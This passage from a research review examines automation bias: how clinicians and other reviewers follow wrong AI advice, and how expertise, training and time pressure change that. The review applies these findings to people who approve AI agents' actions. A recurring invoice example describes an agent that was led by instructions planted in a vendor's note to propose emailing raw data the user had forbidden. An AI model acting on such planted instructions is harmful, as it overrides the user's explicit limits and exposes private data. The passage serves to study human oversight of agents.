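| Strong automation bias | The reviewer noted a conflict with the user's instructions and approved anyway | The reviewer gave a reason that resolves the conflict |

The list leaves out anchoring because coders can't identify it from a single decision without a first estimate or a comparison group. The codebook should also have labels for missing knowledge and for prompts that left out the evidence, or coders will tend to attribute every error to bias.

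Coders should not know how the decision turned out. The recording they see should end when the reviewer clicks, and the sample should include good proposals as well as bad ones. Coders might still work out the right answer from the trace, as Surry and colleagues' physicians probably could, so the researchers could split the work between two teams. Before any reviewer sees a trace, one team would mark the items in it that bear on the decision. The other would code what the reviewers did, without knowing which proposals were bad.

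At least two people should code every decision, or a large random sample of them. For each label, the researchers should publish the kappa calculated before the coders discussed their disagreements, along with how often each coder used the label. They should also report how often each label appears in correct decisions. If coders find "premature closure" as often in approvals of good proposals as in approvals of bad ones, the label may describe ordinary efficient work.

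Coders can agree perfectly and still be wrong about what caused a decision, especially if the manual reduces a bias to something as mechanical as an unopened file. To check this, researchers could randomly add a reassuring line near the start of some traces, as in the proposed reading-time study, and see whether coders who don't know which traces have the line mark premature closure more often in those. If they don't, either the line doesn't cause premature closure or the code fails to detect it, and the reading times would help show which.

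## What expertise changes when the AI is wrong

If many errors blamed on bias come from missing knowledge, reviewers who know more should be harder to mislead. A company choosing someone to oversee an invoice agent would want to know whether to pay for a senior accountant or a junior one who has taken a course in AI. The closest evidence comes from doctors who judged cases with AI advice. None of them approved an agent's actions, so applying these findings to agents is an inference.

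### Catching an expert who follows bad advice

Researchers usually give experts cases with advice that appears to come from an AI, some of it deliberately wrong. They plant errors because a capable AI makes few of its own, and those few may fall on hard cases that the experts would have got wrong anyway.

What the experiment can show depends on the comparison. Let R be the experts' accuracy when the advice is right, W their accuracy when it is wrong, and N their accuracy with no advice. Many studies report only the gap between R and W, which mixes two effects:

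R − W = (R − N) + (N − W)

The gap between a person's accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice combines the help from good advice and the harm from bad advice. If a doctor scores 60% alone, 80% with right advice and 20% with wrong advice, the gap is 60 points, but the bad advice lowered the score by only 40. A study that never measures accuracy without advice can't separate the two effects. Comparing a group that receives some bad advice with a group that receives only good advice shows how much the errors lowered accuracy, but not whether the flawed AI was worse than no AI.

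*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten specialists from Britain's breast-screening service did their everyday task, examining 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the typical reader found 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI.

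### Twenty hours of training in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial, led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians were given the original recommendations, while the other half were given recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

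The trial's registry record, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from.

| | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
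| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors lowered scores only on the cases where they appeared, the loss on the other three was about twice as large, or 28 points on the reasoning score. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors didn't affect the rest, those who consulted it lost about 40 points on the flawed cases. This estimate is rough because a doctor who spots one planted error may also start to distrust the good advice, which would spread the loss over all six cases.

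The scoring also weighted the leading diagnosis heavily, so a doctor who switched from the right disease to the AI's wrong one lost much of the score for that case with that one change. According to the registry record, the best leading diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable one earned 9, and each supporting finding or alternative diagnosis earned 1.

The course may still have helped. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have lost more. It also had no group working without AI. In an earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians with AI training scored 71.4% when they could use a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources only. The cases may have differed, so the two trials can't be compared directly, but Qazi's physicians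 may well have been better off with advice that was sometimes wrong than with none. Their trial does show that 20 hours of training left plenty of room for error. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested what a prompt to scrutinise the advice could add.

### Fifteen years of reading mammograms

Experience in the work itself might protect people better than a course about AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that guides the patient's next steps. A supposed AI suggested a category for every mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first ten, used as practice, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

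RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the study's publisher, gives the size of each group and notes that the very experienced radiologists had been practising for more than 15 years on average. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over all 40 images |
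|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well. An employer who saw only those cases would conclude that experience made no difference. Experience mattered only on the 12 wrong suggestions, where the typical veteran rated five or six images correctly and the typical novice two or three. When the AI's category was too high, inexperienced readers also drifted further toward it than both other groups, which in practice would mean more needless follow-up for healthy women.

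Even so, the veterans got more than half of the 12 wrong. RSNA quotes Dratsch as surprised that highly experienced radiologists were affected at all, though less than their juniors. Only five veterans took part, so a different five could easily have averaged ten points above or below their 45.5% accuracy.

The study had no AI-free condition, so the gaps of 37 points for the veterans and 60 for the novices include any improvement from correct suggestions. The AI was also fictional, and its 30% error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use. The practice images gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Someone who knows only that all ten of a system's suggestions so far were correct might estimate its reliability at 11/12, or 92%, using Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to the record. By that estimate, following the AI on a doubtful image was reasonable.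 A reviewer who has seen an agent handle ten invoices correctly could estimate its reliability the same way.

*Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels, so some of the effect may not depend on the advice coming from an AI.

### Senior and junior residents

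A more recent experiment found that training made far more difference. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging cases, written as reports with no images. Each case came with the AI's estimate of the cancer risk and a short interpretation. Every case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Each resident saw only one version.

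Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. The residents chose the next step for each patient, such as a biopsy or annual screening.

| Correct choice of next step | Sensible estimate | Misleading estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early residents, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
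| Early residents, cancers only | 92% | 48% |
| Advanced residents, cancers only | 88% | 96% |

The advanced residents made just one more mistake in 75 decisions when the estimate was misleading. On the cancers they did better with misleading estimates than with sensible ones, but each result is based on 25 decisions and the difference could be chance. They also noticed the bad estimates. On a scale of 1 to 5, they typically rated their confidence in the AI's figure at 5 when it was sensible and 1 when it was misleading. The early residents typically gave 4 and 3, so they were somewhat suspicious of the misleading estimates, but not enough to act on it.

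Surprisingly, residents with four or five years of training resisted wrong AI advice, though radiologists with 15 years had not. The difference probably has more to do with the tasks than the people. A radiologist reading a mammogram has to find the abnormality and judge how suspicious it looks, and an AI's category can influence both steps. The written cases already described the lump, so the residents only had to know what the description implied. Anyone who knew that could see that an estimate of 10% was plainly wrong for a textbook account of a malignant mass. The scoring in the residents' task was also more lenient, since it grouped the BI-RADS ratings into three bands.

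This suggests that experts resist bad advice best when the evidence against it is explicit. An agent's reviewer would be in the residents' position if the trace stated that report.csv contained raw invoice rows, and closer to the radiologists' position if the reviewer had to work that out from the steps.

We can't tell from the experiment what protected the advanced residents, because all of them had both more years of training and the breast rotation. The early residents were also weaker at the task. They gave the right BI-RADS band in only 57.3% of cases when the estimate was sensible, and for cancers in only 44%, as Dusunceli Atman and colleagues point out. The experiment had no condition without the AI, so it is unclear how much of the drop to 45.3% was caused by the bad estimates and how much reflects these residents' accuracy on their own.

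### Experienced clinicians who agreed more

Not every study finds that experience helps. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten clinicians in an Italian hospital ten real Covid-19 cases each. Each case came with an AI's prediction of whether the patient needed a hospital bed or could go home, and three kinds of explanation for that prediction. Five of the ten predictions each clinician saw were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some would be.

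The clinicians agreed with 86% of the ten predictions on average, although five were wrong. Even if they accepted all five correct predictions, they must have accepted an average of at least 3.6 of the five wrong ones, or 72%. Agreement tended to rise with years of experience. This link was strong among the infectious-disease specialists and weak among the emergency doctors.

With ten people, one or two unusual clinicians could produce such a trend. The study also counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic, and many of those decisions were close calls. Bergomi and colleagues concluded from two clinicians' think-aloud sessions that the misclassified cases were much harder and probably borderline. Agreeing that a borderline patient could go home is a much smaller lapse than missing a cancer. Finally, the clinicians saw all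 five correct predictions first and never recorded their own judgement before seeing the AI's.

Years of experience may have been a proxy for another factor. The three clinicians who said they were familiar with AI agreed with it less, between 70% and 80% of the time, and the trend with experience appeared among those who were not familiar with it. The two clinicians who expressed doubts about AI each agreed with it 90% of the time, so scepticism didn't help. Covid was also new, so twenty years in a specialty would not have taught anyone which Covid patients could safely go home.

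Findings from larger studies are also mixed. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, 34 of which examined expertise. They left out studies with fewer than 30 decision-makers, which would exclude the mammography study, the residents' cases and the Italian survey. Of ten studies that looked at whether clinicians went along with the AI, five found that experts did so less often than non-experts and five found no clear relationship.

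That count mixes good advice with bad, so it can't show whether the experts were catching errors or rejecting correct advice. Two of the studies looked at wrong advice separately, and in both the experts were less likely to follow it. AI support improved performance about equally for experts and non-experts in nine studies, more for non-experts in six and more for experts in two. Most of these studies define an expert by years of experience or rank, which is a crude measure of what someone knows about the case they are reviewing.

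### Knowing the disease in question

*Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment without AI that separated the two. The experiment tested 62 internal medicine residents in Rotterdam for availability bias.

The experiment had three phases, which the residents believed were unrelated studies. First they read cases with a suggested diagnosis and rated how likely it was to be right. Half the residents saw hepatitis and inflammatory bowel disease, and the other half saw a heart attack and a brain disorder called Wernicke's encephalopathy. Next, everyone diagnosed the same eight new cases. Four resembled the first pair of diseases and four the second, but all had a different cause. Coeliac disease, for instance, can look like inflammatory bowel disease, so a resident who had just read about the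 bowel disease should be more tempted to diagnose it.

Finally, the residents saw the name of each disease followed by 24 findings, one at a time, and had up to two seconds per finding to decide whether it belonged to that disease. The researchers counted only the findings that tell similar diseases apart and split the residents into two groups at the median score. The table gives the average number of cases, out of four, in which residents wrongly named a disease from the first phase.

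| | After reading about the look-alike disease | Without having read about it |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who knew less | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Residents who knew more | 0.35 | 0.52 |

The two groups had practised for about the same time, 3.3 and 3.5 years, and rated their experience with these diseases almost identically. They also spent the same time on the misleading cases, about 79 seconds each. Seniority and time spent therefore don't explain why one group was misled by the look-alike nearly three times as often.

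As with the radiologists, the difference in skill barely showed until something misled people. Without the earlier reading, the better-informed residents made 0.52 of these errors and the others 0.61, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The study's evidence is less clear than the contrast between 0.97 and 0.35 suggests. Across all 62 residents, the first phase produced no significant bias. Among those who knew less, the rise from 0.61 to 0.97 just missed significance, so the evidence that they were biased is weaker than the evidence that the groups differed. The researchers also measured knowledge rather than assigning it, so residents who scored well may have been better diagnosticians in other ways. Mamede and colleagues do cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which teaching doctors more about the diseases made them less susceptible to bias, which supports a causal reading. Their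 later work with distracting findings, described above, also pointed to the importance of knowing what separates similar diseases.

Medical studies have reportedly found a slight negative relationship between years of practice and diagnostic accuracy. If so, seniority is a poor way to choose reviewers. A more useful test would resemble the third phase. For an invoice agent, prospective reviewers might look at a series of proposed actions and identify which details separate a permitted report from a forbidden one. Even someone with long experience in accounts would fail if they checked only the recipient and not the contents.

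### Specialists' notes in two hospitals

Every study discussed so far used a simulation in which errors were common and no patient could be harmed. A trial in two hospitals in western China tested whether AI influenced everyday work and did not find that it did. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist either directly or after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot took a history and wrote a report containing a preliminary diagnosis and test suggestions. The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report.

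Tao and colleagues then checked whether the specialists' own notes differed when they had received a report. They trained a program to sort the notes into assisted and unassisted, and it did hardly better than guessing, with an F1 score of 0.57 (which combines the share of assisted notes the program found with the share of its picks that were right). Separate comparisons of history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment showed no significant differences.

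The paper overstates this result when it calls it compelling evidence that the specialists were not simply adopting the AI's output. In a review of cases after the trial, about two thirds of the chatbot's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's notes, and only 3% to 6%, depending on the category, disagreed outright. Most of the remaining notes were blank. When an AI usually suggests what the doctor would have written anyway, the notes don't show whether the doctor copied it or ignored it.

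Of the 111 specialists, 72 rated the reports useful for decisions, and 63 of those 72 named the preliminary diagnoses among the most valuable features. The trial contained no planted errors, so it could not show what specialists do with a bad report. A handful of misdiagnoses that followed the chatbot would go unnoticed among two thousand notes. The trial gives some reassurance that AI advice doesn't change medical decisions wholesale, but it provides little evidence about the rare cases where the AI is wrong, which is where simulations show the damage.

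### When the AI is better than the reviewer

Deferring to an AI that reliably outperforms people can be rational, as Jovchevski and colleagues accept. An experiment that plants errors in half the cases makes sensible people seem to have poor judgment.

The AI's advantage can be very large. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with access to reference materials diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

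The physicians worked alone, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that specialists and medical teams, who would normally handle such cases, took no part. This limits how far the results apply to hospitals, but the study still describes a common situation in which a competent generalist reviews the work of a system that knows much more.

If the generalists' errors on the journal cases were unrelated to the AI's, only the AI would be right in about 162 of the 304 cases, and only the physician in about 18. When exactly one of them was right, it would be the AI nine times out of ten, so a physician who overrode the AI on a hunch would usually make things worse.

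Physicians do seem to override AI too often. In a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In the earlier Pakistani trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who were using it. The radiologists in the mammography study rejected or missed about a fifth of the correct suggestions. If they had copied every suggestion, they would have scored 70%, which is higher than the two less experienced groups scored and about the same as the most experienced group.

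According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together, so doctors who oversee AI could make care worse.

### What deferring removes

A simpler example shows both the strength of that argument and its limit. An AI is right about 90% of yes-or-no cases, a reviewer working alone is right about 70%, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, the expected results are:

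| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Reviewer wrong | 270 | 30 | 300 |

The reviewer and the AI disagree in 340 cases, and the AI is right in 270 of them, or 79%. A reviewer who knows nothing more about a particular disagreement should defer to the AI. Always deferring raises the number of correct decisions from 700 to 900, but it leaves all 100 of the AI's errors in place, including 70 that the reviewer would have got right alone, so the reviewer no longer works as a check.

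A reviewer can do better than either policy by knowing when to disagree. Overriding an AI that is right 90% of the time makes sense only when the reviewer is more than 90% sure, based on evidence independent of the AI. Suppose this reviewer has decisive evidence in 200 of the 1,000 cases and is right in 98% of those and 63% of the rest, or 70% overall. If the reviewer uses their own judgment only in those 200 cases and accepts the AI's decisions in the rest, they replace about 20 AI errors with about 4 of their own, for 916 correct decisions.

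Specific knowledge increases the number of cases in which a reviewer is justified in overriding the AI. If the reviewer knew enough to be that sure in 400 cases, 932 decisions would be correct. Experience that made the reviewer more confident but not more accurate would make decisions worse. The advanced residents' confidence ratings are the most encouraging detail in their study because the residents distrusted the estimates that deserved it.

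Average accuracy also treats all errors as equal. Imagine that the 1,000 cases are an agent's proposed actions, 900 acceptable and 100 harmful. An agent in effect votes "yes" on everything it proposes, so deferring to it means approving everything, for an unsafe approval rate of 100%. A reviewer who judges each proposal independently and is right 70% of the time stops 70 of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 270 of the good ones. If a harmful approval costs k times as much as a wrong refusal, independent review is worth having when:

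70k > 270, or k > 3.9

A reviewer who is much less accurate than the agent is still worth having if approving a bad action does at least four times as much damage as blocking a good one.

That threshold optimistically assumes that the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the agent's. If the agent goes wrong mainly on confusing cases, many of them will confuse the reviewer too. A reviewer who is 70% accurate overall but only 30% accurate on the agent's bad proposals would stop 30 harmful actions and wrongly refuse 230 good ones, so k would have to exceed 7.7.

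Deferring to AI may also erode the knowledge reviewers need to check it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies performed without AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of patients during the three months before AI support became routine at their centres, and in 22.4% during the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop, and it is the only direct evidence the review found. If reviewers of agents lose skill in the same way, the reviewer's accuracy in the example would fall over time. At 60% accuracy, the reviewer stops 60 harmful actions and refuses 360 good ones, and the break-even value of k rises to 6.

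### What an agent's reviewer needs to know

Deferring to the AI makes sense only if it is better at the question the reviewer has to answer, and an agent's reviewer often has to answer a different question from the agent. Microsoft's system and the physicians were both asked what was wrong with the patient. In the invoice case, the agent may well reconcile supplier accounts better than any accountant on staff, and a reviewer who recalculated its totals would mostly be wasting time. But the user decided whether the auditor may see the raw rows, and the agent's skill at reconciling invoices doesn't make it a better judge of that.

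An agent's record of success doesn't show that a particular action is right. A figure such as "right 90% of the time" is an average over ordinary runs, so it doesn't describe the run that produced report.csv, in which an attacker had planted instructions in a vendor's note. Attackers can concentrate errors in the tasks where the agent's record looks best.

The useful expertise in this case is therefore narrow. A clerk who knows that the user asked for "summary totals only" and can see that the attachment contains individual rows has decisive evidence for overruling an agent that is much better at bookkeeping. A senior accountant who knows neither fact may approve the email with more confidence. The studies of doctors make this plausible, but researchers would have to test it with agents, by separately varying how long reviewers have done the work and how much they know about the specific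 task.

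## What time pressure changes

Reviewers need time to check a proposed action even when they know what to look for. People often blame review mistakes on "time pressure", a phrase that covers several different situations. A deadline limits the time for one decision, as when an approval prompt expires after ten seconds. A heavy workload sets no limit on any single decision, but the reviewer may have to fit forty waiting prompts and their own work into the same afternoon. A reviewer with plenty of time may also choose to work quickly.

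Most of the evidence comes from doctors, pathologists and paid online participants who judged cases, some of them with AI advice. Applying it to people who approve agents' actions requires inference.

### What each kind of pressure could do

A deadline does harm if it expires before the reviewer reaches the decisive evidence. Suppose an agent's log has one decisive entry. A reviewer who reaches it rejects 90% of bad proposals and 10% of good ones. A reviewer who doesn't reach it can't tell good proposals from bad and falls back on a habit of either approving 90% of all proposals or rejecting 90% of them.

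| How often the reviewer reaches the entry | Habit otherwise | Bad proposals rejected | Good proposals rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Approve | 82% | 10% | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 50% | Approve | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 50% | Refuse | 90% | 50% | 1.3 | −0.6 |

Under a tight deadline, reviewers who habitually approve and those who habitually deny are equally poor at telling which actions to approve (low sensitivity), but the first group leans toward approving and the second toward denying (criteria on opposite sides of zero). The software's default can also bias decisions. A short deadline makes the whole system more lenient if unanswered prompts expire as "allow" and stricter if they expire as "deny".

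A reviewer with a heavy workload can choose which prompts to rush. Someone with forty prompts waiting can give three minutes to a bank transfer and two seconds to a file search, so sensitivity may hold up for the important prompts but fall sharply for the rest. The criterion probably shifts towards approval, because a refusal often creates more work for the reviewer, who has to explain it or finish the job by hand.

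Reviewers who choose to work quickly don't necessarily lose sensitivity. Those who stop when they are sure will be quick on easy cases and slow on hard ones, which is a good use of time, but those who stop because they want to be done lose sensitivity much as they would under a deadline. Whether reviewers chose their speed also matters for blame. By Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, a reviewer who had time to open the log and didn't may show automation bias, while one whose prompt expired before they could open it does not.

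### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

The tumour-cell experiment described earlier also tested the effect of a deadline. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results. Two later papers analysed the same 28 people, so the three papers count as one experiment. Twenty-five of the participants were pathologists, and 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years of experience. Half of the 20 images came with a ten-second countdown, both when participants worked alone and when they had the AI's estimates.

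The countdown was a bar that changed colour as it ran down, and the image blurred after three quarters of the time had passed. This put strong pressure on participants to hurry, but they could still enter an estimate after time ran out. The researchers chose ten seconds because their fastest pilot tester took that long on average.

To count overturned judgements, Rosbach and colleagues (2026) treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because one kind of DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells. The table gives their results, with errors in percentage points.

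| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, working alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error, with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct first judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of estimates with or without the countdown, but with so few cases the true rate could have risen or fallen by around four points. The 7% also understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 280 estimates include many where this could not happen, since the first judgement was already wrong or the AI was right.

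Errors in overturned cases were about eight points larger under the deadline, so the researchers conclude that it made the bias more severe. This is weak evidence, because the errors varied so much that a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from four points smaller to 21 points larger. The researchers present the comparison as only descriptive.

The rise in reliance from 0.48 to 0.54 was statistically significant, but it may not be a bias. The countdown made the experts' own estimates less accurate, and a person with a less accurate estimate should rely more on advice. If the AI's typical error was 13.6 points, the same as the experts' without the countdown, then by the formula given earlier the best weight on the AI rises from 0.50 to 15.3² / (15.3² + 13.6²), or 0.56. Halving or doubling the AI's error still gives a rise of about three to six points, so the experts may only have been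 compensating for their less accurate estimates.

The AI seemed to reduce the effect of time pressure. The countdown added 1.7 points to the experts' average error when they worked alone and 0.5 when they had the AI, though the difference between those two figures could easily be chance. One of the studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues found a similar but clearer pattern. Time limits made physicians worse at diagnosing a type of lung cancer without AI, while those who had AI support did as well as colleagues with no limit. Relying on the AI to cope with a deadline helps when the AI is right, but it leaves people less protected when the AI is wrong.

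### A deadline that seemed to weaken confirmation bias

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) used the same data to study confirmation bias. The study covered cases where the expert's estimate stayed more than five points off and the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. In these cases the AI had falsely confirmed the expert's mistake.

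For each point of difference between the expert's first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate remained 0.65 points from the AI's without the countdown and 0.56 points with it. The researchers took a positive figure as a sign of confirmation bias, since it means that experts ended up closest to the AI when it had agreed with them. They concluded that the countdown weakened the bias.

However, someone with no confirmation bias would produce the same kind of figure. A person who always moves 35% of the way to the AI's number leaves 65% of the gap, which gives 0.65, and one who always moves 44% of the way gives 0.56. The drop is therefore expected if the countdown simply made the experts rely more on the AI, as the main analysis had already found.

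A fixed weight could mimic confirmation bias, so Rosbach and colleagues ran another check. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer when it was within 15 points of the expert's, compared with 0.43 when it was further away. That is better evidence of confirmation bias, but they did not repeat the check separately for images with and without the countdown, so it remains open whether time pressure weakens the bias.

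### More time for cases where the AI is unsure

The pathologists had less time than they might have wanted. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, approached the problem from the other side and asked whether extra time frees people from an AI's prediction. They describe a person's judgement between two answers as a product of three ratios:

final odds = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the AI's prediction)^β × (prior odds)^γ

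A rational person has α, β and γ all equal to 1, which gives the ordinary rule for updating probabilities. Anchoring on the AI means a β above 1, and confirmation bias means a γ above 1. In the earlier example, the adviser is right 75% of the time, so the reviewer should multiply the odds by 3. A reviewer who multiplies them by 9 has a β of 2, because 3² is 9.

In their first experiment, 47 people recruited online predicted whether school students would pass a class, based on ten facts such as past failures and absences. After 15 practice cases with feedback, each person judged 36 cases with an AI's prediction on the screen. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, in randomly ordered blocks. The researchers introduced errors in eight cases by reversing a correct AI prediction.

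People disagreed with the planted errors 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the other predictions about 10% of the time at every limit. If extra time had only made people more willing to say no, they would have rejected more of the other predictions too. d', a measure of how well people tell bad proposals from good ones, rises from about 1.2 to 1.7 if the planted errors count as bad and the rest as good. These values are approximate because, by the researchers' figures, about a quarter of the other predictions were also wrong. The estimated gain from 15 extra seconds is also uncertain, with an interval of 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

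Participants could not move on until the time for each case ran out, so they could not save time by agreeing quickly, as they could under an ordinary deadline. The experiment therefore tests a compulsory pause as much as a longer time limit. If participants given 25 seconds could have moved on early, they might have used only ten.

Rastogi and colleagues also worked out how to divide limited time between cases. They assumed that more time improves decisions when the AI is unsure, and makes them no better, or worse, when it is confident. If so, the best policy is to give the minimum time to cases where the AI is confident and the rest to cases where it is unsure. For example, if the average is 17.5 seconds per case, the minimum is 10 seconds and the AI is unsure about half the cases, each of those gets 25 seconds.

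They tested this policy on 479 new participants, who knew three facts about each student that the AI did not. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Group | All cases | Cases where the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, 17.5 seconds for every case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds when it was unsure and 10 when confident | 61.0% | 37.5% |
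| The same, with the AI's confidence displayed | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Matching time limits to the AI's confidence did not improve overall accuracy. When the AI was unsure and wrong, extra time alone barely helped, and people did better only when they also saw that the AI was unsure. No group saw the AI's confidence without the matching time limits, so seeing it might explain the whole improvement, as the researchers acknowledge.

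Even the best of these groups did far worse on those cases than people who had 25 seconds and no AI. But the participants had reason to follow the AI, because the researchers had told them it was 85% accurate when it was right in 60% of the test cases. Much of the drop in performance could therefore come from believing a false figure, and more time would not correct that unless people also discovered the figure was false.

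A version of this policy for agents would give the reviewer more time when the agent is unsure. In the invoice case, if the planted instructions left the agent confident, the policy would rush the reviewer through the one prompt that needed attention. Setting review time by how much harm the action could do seems safer.

### Advice before or after, when the clock is running

Asking people to judge before they see the AI's advice takes time, so it might not suit hurried work. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, describes an experiment that compared showing advice before a person's first decision, showing it after, and a mixture that included cases with no advice. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first answered faster and were about as accurate.

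That result favours showing the advice first only if average accuracy is what matters. If an AI is about as accurate as the people it advises, copying it would save time without lowering average accuracy, but would also pass on every one of its errors. For review, the relevant comparison is how people did when the AI was wrong, under each order and time limit.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* also cites evidence that people who had more time were more likely to change their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation. This seems to contradict Rastogi and colleagues, who found that time helped people break away from the AI. But people in the first case had already made their own decision, while those in the second saw the AI's answer first. Extra time could help people move away from whichever answer came first.

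### Why quick answers are often right

In the experiment by Staal and colleagues described earlier, the 117 residents spent less time on their correct diagnoses than on their wrong ones. If hurrying caused most errors, the wrong diagnoses should have been the faster ones. The experiment failed to bias the residents, so it can't show whether speed makes availability bias worse.

Residents rated the cases they got wrong as more complex and said they had put more effort into them. Difficulty probably caused both the errors and the extra time, so it doesn't follow that residents would do better by hurrying.

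Wrong decisions can take longer on average than correct ones because reviewers spend more time on hard proposals, even if the extra time helps. In a made-up example, a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each of 100 easy proposals and judges 95 correctly, then spends 60 seconds on each of 100 hard ones and judges 70 correctly. The correct decisions take 37 seconds on average and the wrong ones 54. A manager who saw only those averages might tell the reviewer to speed up. But if the reviewer spent only 20 seconds on each hard proposal and judged 55 correctly, there would be 15 fewer correct decisions.

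Comparisons between people can also be biased in the opposite direction, because conscientious reviewers may be both slower and more accurate than careless ones. Slowness would then look like the cause of their accuracy. Making a careless reviewer wait would not give them a conscientious reviewer's knowledge or interest in the work. Staal and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each resident with themselves, but differences between cases remain.

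Random assignment solves both problems. If a coin toss decides whether a case gets 20 seconds or 60, hard cases and careful people end up about equally often under each limit, and the remaining difference in accuracy comes from the limit. The researchers then have to compare people by the limit they received, not the time they used. Otherwise, easy cases that people finish early under the long limit would count as fast decisions, and the original problem would return.

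People also can't be relied on to know when they need more time. Residents' average confidence explained only 3% of the variation in accuracy between them. They wanted to look something up in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Experiments that hurried doctors

Some experiments have put doctors under pressure without timing them, with mixed results. The review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes one in which 42 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those who were led to feel that they were falling behind were faster and less accurate than the others. This result is the most relevant to someone with a queue of prompts, because falling behind is closer to a heavy workload than to a countdown.

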